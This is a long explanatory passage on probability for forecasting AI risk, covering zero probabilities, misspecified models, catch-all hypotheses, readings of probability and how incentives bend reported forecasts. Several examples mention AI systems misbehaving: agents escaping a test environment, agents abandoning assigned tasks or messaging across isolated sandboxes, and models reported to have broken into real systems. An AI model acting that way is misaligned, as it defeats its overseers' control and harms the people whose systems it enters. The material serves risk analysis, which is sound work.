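In philosophy, regularity means giving every logically possible claim a probability above 0. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony defended it in 1955 with a variation on the Dutch book. Someone who gives a jump in AI capabilities no chance at all should be willing to promise, for nothing in return, to pay $100 if one happens. They can't gain from this and might lose $100. This is a less serious problem than the usual Dutch book, in which the loss is certain.

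Regularity conflicts with ordinary conditionalization, which assigns probability 0 to every possibility that the evidence excludes. Defenders of regularity can instead use Jeffrey's rule, which does not require any probability to become 0 or 1.

Continuous quantities cause more trouble, because nearly all of their possible values must have a probability of 0. At most ten values can each have a probability of at least 10%, at most a hundred can each have at least 1%, and so on. All the values with positive probability could therefore be written out in a numbered list, but the points on a continuous line can't be. For example, someone who spreads her belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives a probability of 0 to its being exactly fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case as a serious objection to regularity, since her beliefs do not seem incoherent.

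In the mixture example, a gain of exactly 27 also has probability 0 under a normal distribution, but the forecaster still updated on it by comparing densities. This amounts to taking the probability that each component gives to a gain within a tiny distance of 27 and dividing one by the other, so that the distance cancels out. In any case, a published index score is rounded, so it represents a small interval, which has a positive probability.

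This method, which goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov, needs care. Lindley gives an example with two independent quantities, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that they are two AI models' scores on a test, and we learn that the scores are equal. The chance that both are above one half is 1/2 if "equal" means that their difference is almost 0, but 3/4 if it means that their ratio is almost 1, because high scores can be further apart and still have a ratio close to 1. To update on an event with a probability of 0, we therefore also have to say what measurement revealed it.

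The philosopher David Lewis proposed keeping regularity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are larger than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson replied in 2007 with an argument about a fair coin that someone tosses forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. For this to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has a chance of 1/2, and then every later toss must too. But the later tosses are also an endless series of tosses of a fair coin, so the chance that they all land heads should be x again. This gives

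x = x/2,

and the only solution is 0. An infinitesimal fails just as an ordinary number would, because half of it is a smaller infinitesimal.

A defender of infinitesimals can say that the two series have different chances of landing all heads, since the full series needs one more head than the series that starts at the second toss. But the probability of an endless run of heads would then depend on when we start counting, which is hard to believe when the two series are otherwise alike. Alan Hájek and Kenny Easwaran have raised further worries about infinitesimals.

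Hájek has also suggested that two claims can have the same numerical probability without being equally probable. On this view, "the coin is exactly fair" has a probability of 0 but is still more probable than a contradiction, because numbers can't represent every difference in how strongly people believe things. Williamson's example is also a problem for this view. If the two series are equally likely to land all heads, then the possibility of "tails first and heads forever after" adds nothing to the probability. Haverkamp and Schulz published a reply in 2012.

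Another approach, developed by Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, starts from conditional probabilities instead of defining them by a fraction. A person simply has a probability for A given B, for any B that is logically possible, and the ordinary probability of A is its probability given something trivially true. These numbers must obey

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

The usual fraction, P(A and B) / P(B), follows from this whenever B has a positive probability, but P(A | B) also exists when B has a probability of 0. For example, someone can give the next toss a 50% chance of heads on the assumption that the coin is exactly fair, even if she gives that assumption a probability of 0.

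This could help the forecaster who was certain that the index would gain between 5 and 25 points. If she had decided in advance that the chance of a jump, given a gain above 25, would be 90%, she would have an answer where Bayes' rule gives 0/0. It doesn't help Dan, because he gives a positive probability to gains between 26 and 28. The ordinary fraction still applies, so his probability for a jump stays at 0.

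The objections show that regularity can't hold for every exact value of a continuous quantity, but giving exact values a probability of zero does little harm to a forecaster. In QuantEcon's coin example, both people give a probability of 0 to any exact bias, yet their forecasts for the next toss still approach the true probability because they give some probability to biases close to the true one. Giving zero to a whole range of values does much more harm, because no amount of evidence can then raise the probability of that range. Lindley's version of the rule for continuous quantities, which forbids a zero for any such range, seems about right for forecasts about AI.

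### Certainty about mathematics

The exception for logic is harder to apply than it looks. The rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, including the statement that correctly gives the millionth digit of pi. A person who hasn't calculated that digit and gives each possibility 10% is therefore incoherent. A bookmaker who knows the digit could buy a $100 bet on it from her for $10 and be sure to win. But it is hard to see what other probabilities she should give.

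Scientists also learn from mathematics in a way these rules don't allow. In 1915, Einstein worked out that his new theory of gravity implied a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had no new observations. One explanation is that he learned a logical fact he had been unsure of. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension in this explanation, which requires him to be uncertain about logic while otherwise obeying rules that seem to demand certainty about it.

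Some people extend Cromwell's rule to logical facts, according to Arbital. A forecaster can get most of the benefit without doing so by separating a mathematical claim from the claim that somebody worked it out correctly. "This proof has no mistake in it" is a claim about what a person or a computer did, so Cromwell's rule applies to it. If she has found mistakes in five of the 1,000 similar calculations she has checked, she should be about 99.5% confident in the next one before checking it.

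A forecaster can safely give a simple sum a probability of 1, because the chance of a mistake is too small to matter. That chance does matter when a very small probability rests on a long calculation. Suppose a company claims to have proved that its AI system can't reach the internet from a test environment. If there is a 0.5% chance that the proof contains a mistake, and a 10% chance that the system could get out in that case, then the overall chance that it could get out is at least 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. A forecaster can't use the proof to justify a lower figure until someone has checked it more thoroughly.

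## Possibilities that a forecaster's model leaves out

A forecaster can give every outcome a positive probability and still rule something out through her choice of model. Suppose that the number of serious incidents of some kind that become public each year is 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16. She uses the constant-rate model described earlier, with the same prior (a shape of 1 and an exposure of 0.5 years). Under this model every count has a positive probability, even 1,000 incidents in one year. But the underlying rate is the same every year, so she has given a rising rate a probability of 0.

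After three years she expects 2.3 incidents in the fourth, and there are 8. After five years she expects 5.8 in the sixth, and if the doubling continues there will be 32. Her estimate rises every year but never catches up, because it is roughly an average of all the years so far. Between these two forecasts, the standard deviation of her posterior for the rate falls from 35% of its mean to 18%, so she becomes more confident as her forecasts get worse.

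A forecaster who assumes that AI agents behave independently can rule out many of them acting together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of abandoning its assigned task on a given day. If the agents are independent, the chance that ten or more abandon their tasks on the same day is about 1 in 9 million. If instead they share a weakness that makes all of them abandon their tasks on one day in 1,000 and none on any other day, each agent's chance is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of ten or more is also 1 in 1,000. The forecaster can't distinguish these two cases from a record of how often single agents abandon their tasks.

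Most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, according to a September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues that draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They think this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. But a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Each relationship needs its own estimate, which may be too uncertain to improve the model.

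A forecaster who assumes a smooth trend rules out jumps in the same way, as Dan did in the previous section. This is a different mistake from giving a possibility too low a probability, as the superforecasters did with their 2.3% for an olympiad gold medal.

### Updating inside a wrong model

Suppose a forecaster is certain that a safeguard fails in either 25% or 75% of tests, and considers the two equally likely. In fact it fails in 40%. Each failure multiplies the odds on 75% by 3, and each success divides them by 3. After 100 tests with 40 failures, the odds on 25% are 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Yet if the failure rate were 25%, the chance of 40 or more failures would be only about 1 in 1,500.

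Bayes' rule allows this because it only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, however badly all of them fit the data.

Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true failure rate p and a hypothesis q, this is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra logarithmic penalty per test for forecasting q instead of p. Here it is 0.054 for 25% and 0.274 for 75%. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the available hypotheses with the smallest divergence. The forecaster therefore settles on the least inaccurate hypothesis on her list.

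Sometimes more than one of the possibilities in the forecaster's model is closest to the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the posterior may then never settle on one of them. If the safeguard fails half the time, 25% and 75% are equally far from the truth, and the forecaster's log odds move up and down at random. After 100 tests, there is a 62% chance that she is more than 99.8% sure of one of them. With enough further tests, she will at some point become just as sure of the other.

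### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

The probability that comes out of a model is conditional on the model being good enough. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose putting the other possibility back. If X is the event and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 0.1% chance of a particular AI incident. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is seriously flawed, and if it is, she would give the incident a 10% chance. Her overall probability is 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.6%. That is about six times the model's figure, and 84% of it comes from the possibility that the model is flawed.

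Ord and his coauthors estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by assessing three parts separately. An argument is sound if its general theory is adequate, the specific model built on that theory is adequate, and the calculations are correct. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model has a 96% chance of being adequate given an adequate theory, and the calculations have a 99.9% chance of being correct, the argument has a 95% chance of being sound.

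A forecast can fail because of an error in its theory, its model or its calculations, and there are historical examples of each. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, but the theory of the time didn't include radioactive decay, which also heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left an important reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

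Error rates in published science give a rough idea of how common flaws are. One estimate is that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are especially prone to error. A safety analysis for a particle collider used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of one kind of disaster was below 2 in a billion per year. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk of disaster.

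Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary estimates, a flaw in the model could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than estimated. But when the model's estimate is close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, so almost any alternative raises the total. If the model in the example had given 10%, allowing for the flaw would have changed nothing.

A second argument can reduce the problem if it is independent of the first. If two arguments both support a probability of 0.1%, and each has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. The total estimate falls to about 0.12%. Two AI risk models that rely on the same benchmark scores would not be independent.

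The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A). The forecaster has to say how likely the event is if her model is wrong in some way she hasn't identified. Starting from the same 0.1%, reasonable-looking inputs give very different totals:

| Chance of a flaw | Event has a 1% chance if flawed | 10% if flawed | 50% if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.60% | 2.6% |
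| 20% | 0.28% | 2.1% | 10% |

### The catch-all hypothesis

A forecaster can also make room for the unknown by adding "something else" to the list of hypotheses. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this a catch-all in 1970. It is true if every other hypothesis on the list is false, so the probabilities can sum to 1 without the forecaster claiming to have thought of everything.

An example in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) shows why it is hard to use. A food inspector assumes that 1% of dishes are infected with salmonella in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. This result is 3.2 million times more likely in a careless kitchen, but even there the chance is only 1 in 3,125. She then wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every result positive.

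If she had given contaminated strips a prior of only 0.1% and divided the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen, the five positive results would have raised the probability of contamination to 86%. Suppose she had instead given 5% to "something else". To update, she would need the probability of five positives under that hypothesis. But "something else" includes both contaminated strips, which make five positives certain, and strips that never turn positive. Depending on how she weighs such possibilities, her posterior for "something else" could be anywhere from 0 to 99.7%.

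Shimony proposed leaving the catch-all without a number and calculating probabilities only within the list. A forecaster who did this could say that an incident has a 0.1% chance if one of her models is right. This is honest, but someone deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know the chance of the incident whether or not one of her models is right.

The philosopher John Earman considered giving the catch-all a probability and "shaving off" part of it for each new theory. This did not satisfy him, partly because later theories receive less and less. If the catch-all starts at 5% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the fifth gets 0.16%, simply because people thought of it late.

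Wenmackers and Romeijn describe the catch-all with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. They split each new hypothesis off from the catch-all and keep the ratios among the older hypotheses' probabilities the same. Ordinary Bayesian updating guarantees that a person whose list contains the true hypothesis will eventually converge on it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee and offers a modified method that keeps a version of it.

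In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that the difficulty with catch-alls is not a reason to change the standard Bayesian theory, though philosophers commonly take it as one. On her view, a person who thinks of a new possibility has learned to draw a finer distinction within a fixed space of possibilities. Someone holding a wrapped book may wonder whether it is a novel or poetry without ever having heard of short stories. The possibility that it is neither was there all along, and learning about short stories divides it up. Even if this view rescues the theory, a forecaster still needs some other way to decide how much probability to give the catch-all.

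### When a new possibility turns up

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes how beliefs could change after such a discovery. The old possibilities lose probability to the new one, but the ratios between their probabilities stay the same.

Suppose that a forecaster's list for next year is no serious incident (60%), one caused mainly by human misuse (30%) and one caused by a single malfunctioning agent (10%). She then realizes that a group of agents could cause an incident together, and gives this 20%. The other three shrink by a fifth:

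| | Before | After the discovery | After further updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious incident | 60% | 48% | 37.5% |
| Human misuse | 30% | 24% | 18.75% |
| A single agent | 10% | 8% | 12.5% |
| A group of agents | not listed | 20% | 31.25% |

The name comes from running ordinary updating backwards. If the forecaster later rules out the group of agents, conditionalization returns her probabilities from those in the second column to those in the first. Karni and Vierø's theory also allows her to raise a probability from 0% to a positive number, which Bayes' rule never allows.

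The theory doesn't determine the 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either. That is fair, but the forecaster still has to get the most important number from another source.

Keeping the old ratios is also questionable. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) point out that the existence of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. The forecaster may have thought of groups of agents because she read that some agents had exchanged messages between supposedly isolated test environments. This suggests that isolation is weaker than she believed, so she should raise the probability of incidents caused by a single agent relative to that of human misuse.

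*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) handles this by letting the forecaster make an ordinary update while expanding the list. In the last column of the table, the forecaster judges that the report was twice as likely if an incident caused by one or more agents is coming, so the ratio of misuse to a single agent falls from 3 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the discovery brings no other information.

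In these models, the forecaster can still believe after each discovery that her list of possibilities is now complete. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) add a "none of the above" outcome with its own probability. A discovery can lower this probability, as when explorers filled in the map of the world, or raise it, as when the discovery of atoms opened up new questions. After a new kind of AI incident, the forecaster might lower the probability if investigators trace the incident to a single faulty setting, or raise it if the incident reveals a way of failing that nobody had considered.

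### Checking a model and averaging several

The forecaster in the safeguard example could have discovered her mistake by asking how surprising the data were under her best hypothesis. She could have done this without an alternative in mind, and a 1 in 1,500 result would have been a good reason to look for one.

There may be no data on catastrophes to check a model's predictions against. Ord and his coauthors suggest testing whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having one team try to demonstrate the risk while another tries to assess it objectively. Jackson and her coauthors propose checking individual steps. For example, if a risk model includes an estimate of how much an AI system helps novice hackers, researchers can compare that estimate with the results of a randomized trial before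 adding those results to the model.

Participants in their workshop also wanted modelers to keep a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each. They generally agreed that updates should follow major changes, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, rather than a fixed schedule. Someone using the constant-rate model could list the assumption that the rate is not growing, and agree to review it if the count doubles two years in a row.

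Averaging over several models can correct an error without anyone having to notice it. Return to the counts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 95% probability that the rate is constant and 5% that it doubles every year, with the same prior for the first year's rate in both cases:

| Years observed | Constant-rate forecast | Doubling forecast | Probability of doubling | Averaged forecast | Actual count |
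|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11% | 3.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 16.5 | 70% | 12.6 | 16 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 32.5 | 99.99% | 32.5 | 32 if doubling continues |

Giving the second model a 5% chance is enough to correct her forecasts within two years. But she was lucky that one of her two models was right. If the counts had risen because companies disclosed more of their incidents, she would have become just as certain that the incidents themselves were doubling.

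Jackson and colleagues favor using several models, and note that weather forecasters get well-calibrated results by weighting models by their past performance. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to learn such weights. For these events, disagreement between models may be more useful than their average, because it shows which assumptions most affect the forecast.

Heavier tails protect against errors that no listed model describes. In the earlier example of an index that usually gains 15 points a year, the normal distribution for smooth progress put the chance of a gain of 27 or more points at about 0.003%. A Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. With the same center and a scale of 3, it puts that chance at 0.8%. The range that contains the middle half of outcomes barely changes, from 13.0–17.0 to 12.8–17.2.

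### How much to reserve, and what it costs

A forecaster can use her own record to decide how much probability to reserve for unlisted outcomes. If 2 of her last 40 lists of possible outcomes left out what happened, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 3/42, or about 7%, that the next list will too. This only works if the lists were about equally detailed, and it gives little information about how harmful an unlisted outcome would be.

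Without such a record, a reserve is hard to justify, and a forecaster can easily inflate it. The earlier table runs from 0.11% to 10% for the same model, so someone can choose inputs that produce an alarming or a reassuring total. Critics could also object that the same reasoning would count against dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and his coauthors reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. A forecaster can apply the same test to a reserve by asking whether she can name a reason why a flaw in her model would make the incident more likely.

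Reserving probability for flaws in a model also makes scores worse when nothing unusual happens. Suppose a forecaster's model gives 0.1% for each of 1,000 events, and she raises every forecast to 0.6%. If none of the events happens, her total logarithmic penalty is about 6 instead of 1. The higher forecasts score better only if at least three of the events happen. In a tournament with 20 such questions, she would most likely see none and finish slightly behind someone who used the model's forecasts unchanged.

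A forecaster who reserves no probability for unlisted scenarios may underestimate the risk. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and her coauthors describe thought that many current estimates of AI risk may in effect be lower bounds, because any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk. That conclusion assumes that modelers haven't overestimated the risk from the scenarios they did include. A lower bound is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, but it may be good enough for choosing between two safeguards, because unlisted failures don't affect which one is better if they add the same amount of risk under both.

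## Does treating probability as information change the number?

A 10% forecast of a serious AI incident next year can describe the world, the forecaster's belief, or what the available information supports. Philosophers and statisticians still disagree about which. For a single event, the disagreement should rarely change what a forecaster reports. It matters more when other people decide whether to accept her number and how to use it.

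### Three readings of 10%

If 10% describes the world, an incident has a 10% chance of happening next year whatever anyone believes, just as a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year. David Lewis defends this kind of chance in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) and distinguishes it from both belief and frequency. It also changes over time. In his example, a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 has a 42% chance of reaching the center by noon. A bad turn lowers the chance to 26% by 11:30, better luck raises it to 78% by 11:45, and it becomes 100% permanently when the person reaches the center at 11:49.

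De Finetti rejected chances of this kind. He opens *Theory of Probability* by claiming, in capital letters, that probability does not exist. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, explains that he denied only that probabilities are properties of things, like mass or temperature. For de Finetti, they exist as coherent degrees of belief. Lindley held much the same view and described probability as a relation between a person and the world.

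The physicist E. T. Jaynes called probability "a property of our state of knowledge". He thought that two rational people with the same information should ideally give the same probability, whereas de Finetti allowed them to differ as long as each person's probabilities were coherent. Timothy Williamson's "evidential probability" is further still from personal belief, because it measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, even if everyone is irrationally certain that the claim is false. Williamson declines to define it in terms of anything measurable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers doubt it exists.

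The break-ins that Anthropic discovered in July 2026 show how these readings differ. The earliest happened in April, so by June the chance that one of the company's models had broken into a real system was already 100%. An outsider who put it at 10% might still have been reasonable, and public information might have supported that figure. Anthropic's own records supported a figure close to 100%, but nobody had reviewed them yet.

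The statistician David Spiegelhalter gives a simpler case in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024). He flips a coin, looks at it, covers it and asks for your probability of heads. Most people hesitate, then still say 50%, although the coin has landed and the only uncertainty left is their own ignorance of the result. He argues that in most situations there is no true probability for a forecaster to estimate. We can check a temperature forecast with a thermometer, but there is no "probability-ometer" for a 70% chance of rain. His exceptions include quantum physics, roulette wheels and genetic inheritance. He concludes that in other cases it is often useful to act as if probabilities existed.

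Costa objects that this makes probability a convenient fiction, whereas de Finetti and Jaynes both saw it as the logic that rational people have to follow. Andrew Gelman, another statistician, has a different objection in *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025). He agrees that probability doesn't exist, but only in the sense that straight lines don't. Because the Earth isn't flat, the angles of a triangle drawn on the ground never add up to exactly 180 degrees, but geometry is still useful.

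Gelman seems right that a probability isn't suspect just because it is a mathematical construction. But a forecaster can't measure the error in a single 10% forecast the way a surveyor can measure how far a single triangle departs from the ideal. She can only compare many forecasts with what happened.

### Why the report stays the same for one event

Lewis connected chance to belief with a rule he called the Principal Principle. If you are sure that an event has chance x, and your evidence bears on the outcome only through that chance, you should believe in the event to degree x. The rule would not apply to a coin toss, for example, if a witness had told you how the coin landed.

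If you are unsure of the chance, you should average. Lewis imagines someone who gives a 27% probability to a coin having a 50% chance of heads, 22% to a chance of 35%, and 51% to a chance of 80%. This person should believe in heads to degree

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

A forecaster can treat AI incidents the same way. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance of some kind of incident is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. Her forecast for next year is the average, 10.5%. If she reports p, her expected Brier score is

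½[0.01(1 − p)² + 0.99p²] + ½[0.20(1 − p)² + 0.80p²] = 0.105(1 − p)² + 0.895p².

The right-hand side is also the expected score of someone who is certain that the chance is 10.5%. Because the scoring rule is proper, both forecasters do best by reporting 10.5%. If the uncertain forecaster reported one of her two possibilities, 1% or 20%, she would expect a penalty about 0.009 higher.

None of this depends on what the forecaster thinks a probability is. If a believer in objective chance, a follower of de Finetti and a follower of Jaynes all arrive at 10.5%, they have the same best report.

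A forecaster's view of probability could still affect how she arrives at her number. If two forecasters have the same evidence and one says 5% while the other says 20%, then on de Finetti's view neither has a reason to change her forecast. On Jaynes's view, at least one of them has made a mistake, so both should look for it, and one may change her number before reporting it. Jaynes proposed testing for such mistakes by checking that problems in which we have the same knowledge get the same probabilities. This works well for a prize hidden behind one of three identical doors, but it rarely settles a forecast about AI, because it is hard to find two situations about which we have the same knowledge.

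### What a single number leaves out

The forecaster who is torn between 1% and 20% gives the same forecast for next year as someone who is certain of 10.5%. They disagree about almost everything after that. The table assumes that the yearly chance, whatever it is, stays fixed and that the years are otherwise independent:

| | Equally likely to be 1% or 20% | Certainly 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Incident next year | 10.5% | 10.5% |
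| Incidents in both of the next two years | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Second-year forecast after an incident in the first | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| Second-year forecast after a quiet first year | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| No incident in ten years | 50.6% | 33.0% |
| Incidents in at least three of ten years | 16.1% | 7.9% |

The 2.0% is the average of 0.01% (1% squared) and 4% (20% squared). Dividing it by 10.5% gives the forecast of 19.1% after one incident. An incident is 20 times as likely at a yearly chance of 20% as at 1%, so a single incident raises her probability for the higher figure from 50% to 95%.

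Her forecast rises by almost nine percentage points after an incident but falls by only one after a quiet year, while the other forecaster's never changes. Lewis calls a belief like the second forecaster's resilient, a term he borrows from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A person who is certain that a coin is fair should still say 50% after seeing 86 heads in 100 tosses, although it may be unreasonable to remain certain.

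Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a fair coin, a coin you suspect is biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labeled heads and tails. The right probability for heads is 50% in all three cases. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows, and that a listener who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. He thinks demands for "meta-probabilities", or probabilities of probabilities, don't make sense outside a few toy cases.

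He is right about a single event, but an official planning for ten years needs the rest of the table. A forecaster can supply it with ordinary probabilities by answering more questions, such as how likely it is that both years have incidents, or what she would forecast for the second year if the first has an incident.

### Acting as if there were a true rate

A person who doesn't believe in chances might ask what the 1% and 20% refer to. De Finetti answered this in 1931 with a theorem about exchangeable events. A forecaster regards years as exchangeable if the order of incidents and quiet years doesn't change the probability she gives. In the example, she gives the same probability, 8.5%, to an incident followed by a quiet year and to a quiet year followed by an incident.

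De Finetti proved that if she feels this way about a series of years that could continue forever, there is some distribution over a rate r for which

P(a particular series with k incident years out of n) = average of rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

A forecaster who judges only that the order of outcomes doesn't matter has to forecast exactly as if there were a fixed, unknown rate and she had a prior over it. In the example, her prior puts half its weight on 1% and half on 20%. If she spreads the weight evenly from 0% to 100% instead, she gets Laplace's rule of succession.

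The series has to be able to continue. Suppose a company knows that exactly one of its two products has a fault, and that each is equally likely to be the faulty one. Order makes no difference here either, but the chance that both have a fault is 0. No unknown rate r could produce these probabilities, because the average of r² can't be 0 when the average of r is one half.

Spiegelhalter calls it remarkable that purely subjective judgments can oblige us to act as if events had objective chances. But the theorem doesn't show that the judgments are correct. A forecaster who expects the use of AI to keep growing should think that a quiet year followed by an incident is more likely than the reverse. Years are therefore not exchangeable for her, and no single rate represents her beliefs. She might do better by treating uses of the same system as exchangeable.

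False assumptions sometimes do little harm. Spiegelhalter describes a trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 people hospitalized with COVID-19. Among patients on ventilators, those who received the drug had a 29% lower daily risk of death. The standard analysis assumed that everyone in a group had the same underlying chance of survival, which was obviously untrue, but the effect was so strong that a more realistic model would have made little difference. The record of serious AI incidents is much too short to make false assumptions similarly harmless.

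### When rewards change the report

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy only for a forecaster who cares about nothing except the score. Suppose she believes 10%, and that each percentage point she adds to her published forecast brings her attention that she values as much as an improvement of 0.001 in her Brier score. Her expected penalty, less the value of the attention, is

(p − 0.10)² + 0.09 − 0.1p,

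which is lowest when p is 15%. If the question resolves so far in the future that she cares only a tenth as much about the score, the same attention moves her best report to 60%. A forecaster who gains influence by sounding calm would shift downwards in the same way.

The economist Tim Harford wrote about such motives in the *Financial Times* in September 2026. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success with his methods but was good at advertising the forecasts that came true. The astrologer of King Louis XI correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. Louis decided to have him executed but first asked him to predict his own death, and the astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king.

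Some questions about AI give forecasters a reason to report a low number. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that a person rewarded for correctly forecasting unimaginable wealth should say it won't happen, because the reward would then be worth less. If a forecaster believes q, and the score matters v times as much to her when the event happens as when it doesn't, her best report under the Brier rule is

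qv / (qv + 1 − q).

If she believes the probability is 10% and v is one half, her best report is 5.3%. For human extinction, v is 0 because nobody would be alive to benefit from a good score, so her best report is 0% whatever she believes.

Rewarding forecasters for agreement avoids waiting for the outcome, but it can encourage them to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 20% but expects the other forecasters' median to be 5%. Her best report is 5% if the organizers reward only predicting that median, and 12.5% if half of her score depends on the outcome and half on the median.

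The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 scored its long-term questions by agreement among forecasters. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine this method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to guess what others will say than by seeking it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption because there is so little evidence about extinction from AI. The second weakened when the organizers published the tournament's medians, which future participants can copy with small adjustments. The range of forecasts might then narrow even though nobody had learned anything.

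### Warnings that prevent the event

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose a company plans to release an AI system with a 20% chance of causing a serious incident. A delay for extra safety work would reduce that chance to 4%, and the company will delay if a respected forecaster publishes a figure of 10% or more.

| Published forecast | Company's response | Chance of an incident | Expected Brier score |
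|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Releases on schedule | 20% | 0.186 |
| 10% | Delays | 4% | 0.042 |
| 20% | Delays | 4% | 0.064 |

Any forecast she publishes will be wrong, because a forecast below 10% leads to a 20% chance and a forecast of 10% or more leads to a 4% chance. The Brier rule no longer rewards honesty either, because her best report is 10%, the lowest number that makes the company delay, even though she will believe 4% as soon as she publishes it.

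She can avoid this by publishing two forecasts, 20% if the company releases the system on schedule and 4% if it delays. Neither number depends on which the company chooses. But as Sempere notes, a forecast that assumes no preventive measures can't be resolved once people have taken them. If the company delays and nothing happens, her 20% may look like a false alarm to anyone who doesn't know it assumed an on-schedule release.

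The condition also needs to be specific. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with asteroids. The chance of an asteroid impact without human intervention is well defined, because asteroids exist whatever people do. AI risk has no such baseline, since companies build the systems and make them more controllable as a normal part of product development. A forecast should therefore be conditional on a choice somebody might make, such as "the company releases this system in March without outside testing", rather than on "nobody does anything about safety", which will never happen.

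### Is the number itself at fault?

Some critics reject any probability for an event that has no frequency. Alexander replies that everyone accepts statements like "people probably won't land on Mars before 2050", and that a percentage makes the same kind of statement more clearly. Spiegelhalter illustrates the problem with vague words using the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. US military planners gave the invasion a 30% chance of success, but the report that reached President Kennedy called it "a fair chance".

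Alexander goes too far when he says that someone with no knowledge should give AI a 50% chance of destroying the world. If that person also listed a disaster that some people survive, the same reasoning would give each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. But Alexander adds that nobody is so ignorant, since we know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him about the principle. Their own criticism is that estimates of extinction risk from AI are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause.

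Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize the scoring. A forecaster who is unsure of the risk has a range in mind, and a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting its mean, though they suggest that the median might be closer to what people mean by her true belief. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 3.4%. But the mean is the right probability to give for whether the event will happen. Out of 1,000 separate risks that looked like this to a well-calibrated forecaster, about 34 would happen, whereas the median implies one. The mean is also the best report under the logarithmic score, contrary to their claim that its infinite penalty for a mistaken 0% makes it rational to report the high end of the range.

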